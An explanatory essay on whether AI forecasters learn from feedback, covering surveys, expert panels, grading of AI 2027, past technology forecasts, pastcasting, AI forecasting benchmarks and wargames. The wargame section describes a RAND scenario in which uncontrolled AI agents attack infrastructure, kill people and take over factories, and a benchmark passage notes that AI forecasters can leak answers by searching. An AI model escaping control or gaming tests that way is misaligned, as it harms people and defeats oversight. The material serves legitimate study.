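The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings went up. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but that rating went up too. Many respondents had argued that models would not design truly new weapons, which seems to have been right. But the rating could also rise if models gave substantial help to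 people with only basic training, and respondents wrongly expected that they wouldn't. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

### A panel that reality overtook

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 better-known experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists and the other kinds of expert.

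Several of the panel's forecasts proved too low within about a year. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the score passed 90% in 2026 and reached 94% by September. He adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

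The panel did better on the wider economy. Most members expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared.

The most dramatic miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers, all published at leading conferences, estimated when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium list. The list has seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved at the time. The researchers' median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Two months later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just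 solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

The researchers had expected a solution to take about 30 years, and it took less than two. If a typical researcher assumed the same chance of a solution each year until one was found, reaching 50% after 30 years requires a chance of about 2.3% a year, or between 4% and 5% over the first two years. The panel of experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 panel members in August and September 2025, and their median answer was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread the same way over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts gave less than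 30% for the whole period.

A simple rule based on the problem's age would have done worse still. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so somebody using that rule might have given a proof in 2026 a chance of well under 1%. Past frequencies are a poor guide once the process that generates the events has changed. Todd, who had forecast unusually fast progress on the panel's benchmark questions, also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who got it right, with a prediction in July 2025. But so many people make public predictions about AI that some will be right about almost anything, so we would need to see how Schmidt's other forecasts turned out to judge his skill.

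### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over coding and then AI research itself during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that actual progress kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

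At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take about 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in December 2027. An error of 8 to 13 months is small compared with that of the 2054 forecast, although the earlier predictions in any scenario are also the easiest.

The grade depends on several choices. The figures of about 65% come from first averaging within categories, such as benchmarks or computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph published with the scenario, and that graph contained an error. Estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at AI companies fell behind mainly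 because Lifland and Kokotajlo decided that their starting estimate had been too high. They also graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result so that others could check it.

Progress was slower than in the scenario on some measures and faster on others. In the scenario, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. But its revenue was about $20 billion a year, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, and the gap in revenue has since grown. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

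### Looking for improvement in the same people

None of these results is enough on its own to show that forecasters learned. A forecaster can be accurate from the start, or become accurate because events come to match what they always believed. To test for learning, we need to follow the same forecasters over time.

Todd gives the most explicit account of correcting mistakes. In March 2025 he described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Reviewing those descriptions, he judges about three on track and three or four too slow. For the panel in August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% a year early. He also forecast a score of 23% on a set of hard programming problems, and AI passed that score by the end of 2025. Three of his five panel forecasts still fall within the ranges he gave, and the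 other two were much too slow.

Todd names two errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. He came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

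The second correction looks like real learning, because it is a general point about how scores grow that Todd could have checked against the history of many benchmarks. It applies only at low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. The first correction is less clearly learning, because he had to guess which of two trends would continue, and the faster one did. Both corrections also moved his forecasts toward faster progress, in a year when such forecasts tended to be more accurate. Todd doesn't compare his later accuracy with that of a trend line or of other panellists, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from his own skill.

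The panel as a whole has also revised its views modestly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute matched across the two surveys, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings barely changed, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

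Superforecasters seem to have reacted more strongly to events than experts did. They initially predicted slightly slower progress than experts, but by spring 2026 they predicted faster progress. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts, and they expected artificial general intelligence three years earlier than experts did. In Steinhardt's contest, by contrast, superforecasters kept underestimating progress after a year of surprises. It is too early to tell whether the new dates are better.

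The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have revised more often than anyone else here. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give their reasons for moving the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
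| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Some of Kokotajlo's reasons in April were new measurements, which lowered his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. Another was his impression that Claude Opus 4.6 was very good, which led him to lower the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. That change may have been wise, but it can't be tested until an Automated Coder exists.

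By August they had added a method that produces more feedback. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after m months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(m / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The formula then gives an uplift of 3 in January 2027, 5 in June 2027 and 20 in May 2028. Forecasters who are wrong can find out before May 2028.

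They do, however, need to measure uplift, and the feedback on it is poor. This matters because people can learn from fast progress only where somebody measures it well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey, but staff may well exaggerate. The same formula puts the Automated Coder in about May 2029 if the true figure in August was 1.2, and in about September 2027 if it was 4.

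### Whether one trend rewarded one belief

Anyone who has expected fast AI progress since 2021 has usually looked accurate. Even without reading any results, they would have beaten most forecasting panels on MATH, the Mathematical Olympiad, revenue and the Millennium problems. This is the main reason to doubt that recent successes show skill acquired through practice.

The 2025 survey allows a partial test of whether expecting fast progress makes forecasts more accurate, because respondents also reported when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those with later dates, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Expecting fast progress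 was not enough to do better among these respondents, since progress was faster than the median forecast on Cybench but slower on SWE-bench Verified.

But nearly everyone in that survey was optimistic about AI's progress, and respondents differed much less from one another than from the expert panel. At the start of 2025, they forecast that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by December. Todd's forecast for the panel, made that August, was 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of its members. The panel's experts had more recent evidence and more distinguished careers, but their forecasts were still much less accurate. The survey's respondents may have followed benchmarks more closely, or their optimism may have happened to suit 2025. A slowdown would help to show which explanation is right.

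Staff of the AI Futures Project also entered the 2025 survey, and their errors were fairly consistent with a fixed belief in rapid progress. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most from expecting rapid progress on Cybench. Vollmer did worst by expecting too much on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two by expecting too much on RE-Bench. However, they also did well with a more cautious forecast, that public concern about AI would grow less than others expected.

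A second survey closed in January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion at the end of that year. Once those questions resolve, researchers can compare everyone who answered both surveys with first-time entrants, and with a trend line drawn on the day of the survey. Returning forecasters who had learned from 2025 would have checked how old the revenue figures were and predicted less change in public opinion, rather than just raising all their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to identify its most accurate panellists and examine their beliefs about other topics. Both comparisons will be harder to interpret if people get help from AI systems, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found to perform nearly as well as professional forecasters.

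### From benchmarks to politics

In 2021, before the surveys, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story written over a weekend workshop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical claims mostly held up. Kokotajlo had predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected AI propaganda to surge, AI to shift people's political views, and the internet to split into separate ideological worlds, such as one for a Christian coalition.

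Four years later, *AI 2027* showed the same split between technology and politics. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track. The scenario also said China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but it had not, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing. The same forecaster has therefore been right about the technology twice, several years apart, which is hard to put down to luck alone, but there is less sign that his political forecasting improved in between.

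According to Nardo, people forecast AI well by taking steady growth on a graph seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. That method can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame if they lose their jobs. Nardo thinks such questions will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and suspects this is why *AI 2027* came with wider ranges of dates than *What 2026 Looks Like*, even though a team spent months on it and was forecasting a much shorter period.

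The division between technology and society is not exact. Revenue depends on customers, yet extending Anthropic's growth of roughly ten times a year would have given accurate forecasts until well into 2026. Many respondents to the 2025 survey seem to have extended a trend too, but they assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year. Public opinion has barely moved on the measure in the 2025 survey, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. Forecasters had past figures to extend in both cases, but they have none for a decision by China to merge its laboratories or for the public's response to a serious AI accident.

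Tournament forecasters have shown that people can predict political events a few months ahead, mostly by starting from how often similar things have happened. AI forecasters could practise on the politics of AI, using questions about bills, court rulings and export controls that resolve within a year. Few scored questions since 2020 have been of this kind, so the people with the best records on benchmark questions have had little chance to find out whether they can predict AI politics well.

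## Practice on past technologies and already resolved questions

Forecasters who don't want to wait for outcomes can turn to events that have already happened. Researchers can score old forecasts, such as a 1967 list of inventions expected by 2000, to learn how well people have foreseen new technology. Forecasters can also predict a past event using only the evidence available at the time, a method known as retrodiction or pastcasting. This could give them practice, because they can see the answer as soon as they have committed to a probability.

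### What became of old technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with a panel of eight experts. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable hit) to 5 (a bizarre miss), and that Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

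Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true, partly because they gave some innovations on a separate "less likely" list a chance as high as 83%. If they had put 90% on each of the 100 forecasts, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored a much better 0.25.

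*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert opinion was best at predicting whether it would. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead were right 38–39% of the time, and those for 11 years or more only 14%, even though longer forecasts were allowed a larger error. For a forecast to count as right, the event had to happen within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out and a 20-year forecast six.

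Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a far more optimistic conclusion. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the grading. Fye and colleagues required the date to be roughly right, whereas Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a working system existed anywhere by 2020, however early it had appeared. Kott and Perconti also excluded vague forecasts. Their own results change with the measure too:

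| What counts as success | Share of the 81 forecasts |
|---|---|
| More than half true | 73% |
| At least half true | 81% |
| A promising area of research, even if the system doesn't exist | 89% |

One source on the list expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of them was bound to be right. Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one on the list had predicted.

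The studies do agree that people forecast computing better than other technology. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its rising capabilities and falling costs were already clear trends in 1967. This is encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities, as long as the trends last, but less so for forecasts of how people will use AI. *Futurism's Track Record*, which offers impressions rather than a systematic survey, rates past futurists as fairly good on what would be feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting long-term social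 consequences.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for firmer lessons in such studies and mostly failed to find them. Few of the old forecasters had stated their confidence, and there was rarely a simple rule or a poll from the same period to compare their forecasts with, so it is hard to tell whether a 45% hit rate was impressive. He also commissioned Fye and colleagues to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

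These records are also weak evidence about the effect of practice, because nobody assigned some of the forecasters to training and others to none. Muehlhauser found no sign that Kahn and Wiener had ever practised calibration, so at best the hit rates measure what people achieved without practice.

### The same futurists, graded twice

In 2022 two writers looked at the records of famous futurists and came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted people who had not become famous for being right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a research consultancy, searched 475 files of their nonfiction for predictions and graded each as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky kept those that looked at least 30 years ahead and left the ambiguous group out of the percentages.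 The last column below instead counts that group as wrong:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate with it counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions that Arb rated as difficult. Only 1 of the 17 difficult predictions with clear results was correct.

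The software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. The best of those with enough clear predictions to score got 10% right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Luu also objects to Arb's grading, arguing that near misses should count as misses and that some of the predictions marked correct could not have been wrong, such as a statement that something "may well" happen.

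Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He claims to be right 86% of the time, counting predictions that were "essentially correct" but off by a year or two. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited for this claim and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. Volunteers had also rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 12% of their individual ratings were "true", but when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three predictions came out as true.

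Averaging each prediction's ratings is a harsh test. If three people rate a prediction "true" (1) and one rates it "false" (5), the average is 2, or only "weakly true". But pooling all the ratings gives some predictions more weight than others, because volunteers skipped questions as they liked. Kurzweil does poorly by either method. The three science fiction writers fall between Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's much lower opinion, and readers would need to look at the predictions to judge which opinion is fairer.

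Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about whether AI forecasters should do better than past forecasters. Karnofsky argues that they should, because the science fiction writers were mostly guessing, whereas people who forecast transformative AI have surveyed researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained their calibration. Luu replies that stating probabilities doesn't help if the important numbers are guesses. In one report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing would become, and Luu thinks nobody with deep knowledge of chips chose that input.

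Luu observed that the people who predicted well knew their subject in detail and went back over their mistakes. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine testable predictions about the software industry in 2004, got about half right by Luu's count and thought Luu had marked too generously. Most of the futurists, by contrast, picked out their successes and went on using the same methods. We would expect this if forecasters learn from correction. However, Luu chose the accurate predictors from memory, already knowing they had been right, and admits this could bias the comparison.

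### Forecasting the past from its own evidence

*Introducing Pastcasting* describes a website where people can practise on questions that have already resolved. A user sees a question from Metaculus or a similar site, searches for information published before a chosen date, and gives a probability. The site then reveals the answer and compares the user with the crowd that forecast the question at the time. If the event happened, the score is:

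score = log(user's probability / crowd's probability)

If the event didn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the user and the crowd each gave to it not happening. Copying the crowd scores zero, so users gain only when their forecast is more accurate than the crowd's. They can complete as many practice loops in an afternoon as they otherwise would in months.

Most of these questions concern recent news. To practise on a technological transition, a trainer could turn Kahn and Wiener's list into an exercise on the spread of computers and other post-war technology:

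- The cut-off date is 31 December 1967.
- Participants may read books, newspapers, journals and statistics published by then, but no later histories.
- The trainer picks twenty of the 100 innovations at random, and rewords each as a question with a clear answer by the end of 2000.
- Participants give probabilities and reasons, then see the outcomes and their Brier scores.

Four of the answers might look like this:

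| Question for the end of 2000 | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will most large US companies use computers? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will at least a million US homes receive television directly from satellites? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Will doctors have kept a person in hibernation for a month? | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Will US mining companies routinely use nuclear explosives? | 40% | No | 0.16 |

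The average is about 0.08. Someone who shared Kahn and Wiener's apparent confidence and said 90% each time would score 0.41. These four were among the clearest hits and misses on the list, so twenty picked at random would be harder. The participant would next find out why 40% was too high for nuclear mining, perhaps by looking for what people in 1967 already knew about its cost and fallout, and then try another twenty questions.

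The trainer could also ask about social consequences, such as how many clerks would lose their jobs.

### Why the past is a difficult teacher

The obvious problem with practising on past questions is that people know what happened. The pastcasting website lets users skip questions they know the answer to, but the remaining questions are obscure, while the transitions most like transformative AI are famous. Nobody today can forecast whether a country would build an atomic bomb by 1945 using only the evidence available in 1939. Vague knowledge also causes problems. One user of the website remembered that certain events had happened but not whether they had happened before the deadline. Another found that the descriptions of 2 of 30 questions gave away the answer.

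Trying to ignore the outcome doesn't solve this. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical episodes and told some how the episode had ended. Those who were told the ending judged it to have been more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. They also overestimated how well they would have predicted it without being told. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A National Academies report on disruptive technology notes that, in hindsight, it is "immediately obvious" that useful data had been available before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is much harder to tell which data matter when they are mixed with thousands of false alarms.

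Hindsight also affects which cases a trainer thinks of. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* recounts how Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. People remember this because the telephone succeeded, and forget the many companies that rightly refused useless patents. Someone who practised only on famous cases would wrongly conclude that sceptics are nearly always wrong. Drawing questions at random from an old list reduces this bias, though the list still contains only what somebody at the time thought worth predicting.

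A trainer also has to decide which cases resemble AI. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, but less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb. A forecaster trained on electrification would learn to expect long delays, while one trained on fission would learn that a determined government can move very fast. Both would get accurate feedback, yet they would draw opposite lessons about AI. Researchers could check which features of a technology go with fast change if there had been hundreds of large transitions, but there have been few.

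### AI forecasters that practise on thousands of questions

AI systems can get far more of this practice than people can. In outcome-based training, a language model gives a probability for a resolved question, a program scores it, and training adjusts the model to make better-scoring answers more likely. Probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough get worse Brier scores on average, so over many questions the training pushes the model towards accurate ones without anyone needing to tell it how to reason.

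Developers can also use outcomes to correct a model's forecasts without changing the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models hedge too much, giving perhaps 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. It corrects this with a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50%. A simple version squares the odds, so a forecast of 60%, or 1.5 to 1, becomes 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The right amount of correction depends on how earlier forecasts turned out.

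Engineers can also practise on past questions. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how the company tests each change to its AI forecaster on 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the outcome. A full test costs about $2,000 and takes hours, whereas a live tournament takes months. The company's system beat the best single model in the comparison by 0.010 on a scale like the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Human forecasters have only a few hundred results each, so they could hardly ever detect such a small improvement in their own forecasting.

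### How answers leak into tests

All of this depends on keeping the answers away from the AI. A model can learn an outcome during training if its developers collected the training text after the event. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that an AI with access to today's web can look up the outcome of a past event instead of forecasting it.

Limiting searches by date doesn't fully solve this. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 88 days of news to AI systems, found faults in the date filters of commercial search services and used a saved collection of articles instead. The order of search results can also leak information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that an earlier edition of FutureSearch's test ranked old pages with a live Google search. Old articles about an obscure politician could rise to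 the top if that politician later won an election. The paper's own archive uses only pages captured before the cut-off date and ranks them without any later information.

A little leakage can matter a lot because good forecasters' scores are so close. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.14 without leakage, but it finds the answers to 5% of the questions and gets those exactly right. Its score improves by 0.007, which is most of the lead FutureSearch reports over the best single model.

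In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) prevented search results from revealing the outcomes by saving the results while the questions were still open. Every two days they recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions, and once the outcomes were known they gave the same results to different models. All the models they tested were less accurate than the market. The models could not run their own searches, so the test measures how well they reason from fixed evidence but not how well they find it.

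### Drawing level with superforecasters

Live questions are the safest test because nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench uses them to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions ask about figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI made the best of them, and xAI and Google DeepMind made others. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so give an AI less chance to win by looking up a lot of data. The p-values range from 0.14 to 0.41, so the results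 are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small difference in either direction.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had objected to earlier claims of this kind in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written in early 2026. The company complained that the superforecasters gave their forecasts in 2024 and that the AI systems answer different questions. Researchers adjust for the questions' difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. And if enough systems enter, one of them may beat the superforecasters by luck.

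Good Judgment also pointed out that superforecasters had a large lead on market questions, but they no longer do. The complaint about old forecasts still applied in July, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new ones from superforecasters in autumn 2026. Luck now seems a weaker explanation because 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results on dataset questions, although many of those entries probably share underlying models.

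### From sixty days to the 2040s

AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and at least some of their developers used resolved questions to improve them quickly. But none of those thousands of questions concerns a completed AI transformation, so AI forecasters, like human ones, cannot practise on one.

Systems that seem equal can perform differently when the forecasting horizon is even modestly longer. FutureSearch ran one model with two different sets of software for searching and reasoning. The two versions tied when forecasting 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one still had a Brier score of about 0.145, while the other's had worsened to 0.154.

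Corrections learned from short-range forecasts could even make long-range forecasts worse. Language models' forecasts for the next few months are too cautious, so developers push them towards 0% and 100%. Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about events 33 years ahead. If AI systems' forecasts are also overconfident over decades, the same adjustment will make them more so.

Developers could train an AI on longer horizons, but only if it didn't know the outcomes. To practise ten-year forecasts that resolved in 2026, it would have to know nothing from after 2016. A model trained only on text from before 1968 could do the Kahn and Wiener exercise without the hindsight that spoils it for people. It would know much less than today's models, and there is far less text from that period to train on. But researchers could train it on questions that resolved within a year and check whether this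 training improved its forecasts for 2000.

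## Tabletop exercises, wargames and other simulated practice

Nobody knows in advance how an invented crisis will end, so people can practise on one without hindsight distorting their judgment. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in flight simulators, and trainee surgeons practise on models before operating on patients. Researchers have tried something similar for AI, using games in which players run governments and AI companies for an afternoon. But flight simulators teach real skill because engineers have checked that they behave like real aircraft, and nobody can yet check a simulated AI transformation in the same way.

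### What makes a flight simulator work

Before airlines train pilots in a simulator, regulators compare it with measurements from the aircraft itself. When a pilot pulls back on the controls, the simulated nose has to rise about as fast as the real one did in test flights. Instructors can then work out how much flying time the simulator saves:

hours saved per simulator hour = (aircraft hours needed without a simulator − aircraft hours needed after simulator training) / simulator hours

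Suppose trainees need ten hours in an aircraft to learn a manoeuvre, but only seven if they first spend five hours in a simulator. Each simulator hour then saves 0.6 hours of flying. In medicine, researchers can randomly assign half of a group of trainee surgeons to practise on a simulator, then count everyone's errors in real operations.

Flight simulators are less reliable where engineers have little data on how aircraft behave, and for years most of them reproduced a full stall badly for this reason. Designers of AI exercises have no data on any part of a completed transformation. They could, however, check how well role-players predict what governments, companies and unions do in conflicts, since many such conflicts have already happened.

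### Roles, turns, dice and debrief

In a tabletop exercise, participants make the decisions of governments, companies or other actors in a role-played scenario. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version of a game about AI called Intelligence Rising. They had tested the game at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. A typical game runs like this:

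1. Players take roles. In the more structured version there are eight: the president and defence minister of both the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent.
2. They negotiate, then choose secret and public actions, such as regulating AI, spying on a rival or poaching its researchers.
3. The facilitator decides what those actions achieve, which is called adjudication. In the structured version, dice decide whether research succeeds, and a player rolls one die for each unit of "talent" assigned to a project.
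4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed, and the next turn begins. In the looser version, a game has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years.
5. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what happened in secret. Players discuss how well they met their goals, what surprised them, and which results they found unrealistic.

One game's scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Sources in the game confirmed that someone had developed artificial general intelligence, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

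RAND uses a shorter format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 players act as the officials who advise the US president on national security. In this scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players must recommend a response without knowing who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

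RAND's players make two decisions and then look back on the first, which is a very short practice loop. Staff write the scenario in advance, so players never find out whether their first recommendation would have worked. In Avin and colleagues' game, players do see consequences, but the facilitator and the dice determine them.

The AI Futures Project runs a third kind of exercise, based on its *AI 2027* scenario. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the group's *About Us*. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that is better than any human at coding and China has stolen a copy. The group has run it more than 30 times, with participants including researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

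RAND has run the most exercises. Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts its total at "hundreds". Most players probably play only once or twice, so facilitators get far more practice than anyone else, though much of it is practice at running exercises.

### What players tend to do

In almost all of the structured games that Avin and colleagues ran, players spent as much as they could on more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to get a good outcome. They found it easier to agree if they started early or faced a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. As AI gave them more options, some became overwhelmed and chose at random or took the first option that seemed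 good enough.

The AI Futures Project reports that most of its games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated into a third world war. The cyberattacks are unsurprising, since the game begins just after one side has stolen the other's AI.

RAND's players mostly discovered what they didn't know. In the Robot Insurgency runs, their recommendations depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't easily do both, so they wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which those were or whether anyone could shut them down.

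These findings come from four runs with about 50 participants, 33 of whom were analysts from RAND and elsewhere rather than current or former government officials. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. Every group raised the concern about tracing attacks, which suggests that it didn't depend on one participant, but all four were responding to a scenario RAND had built around an unidentified attacker.

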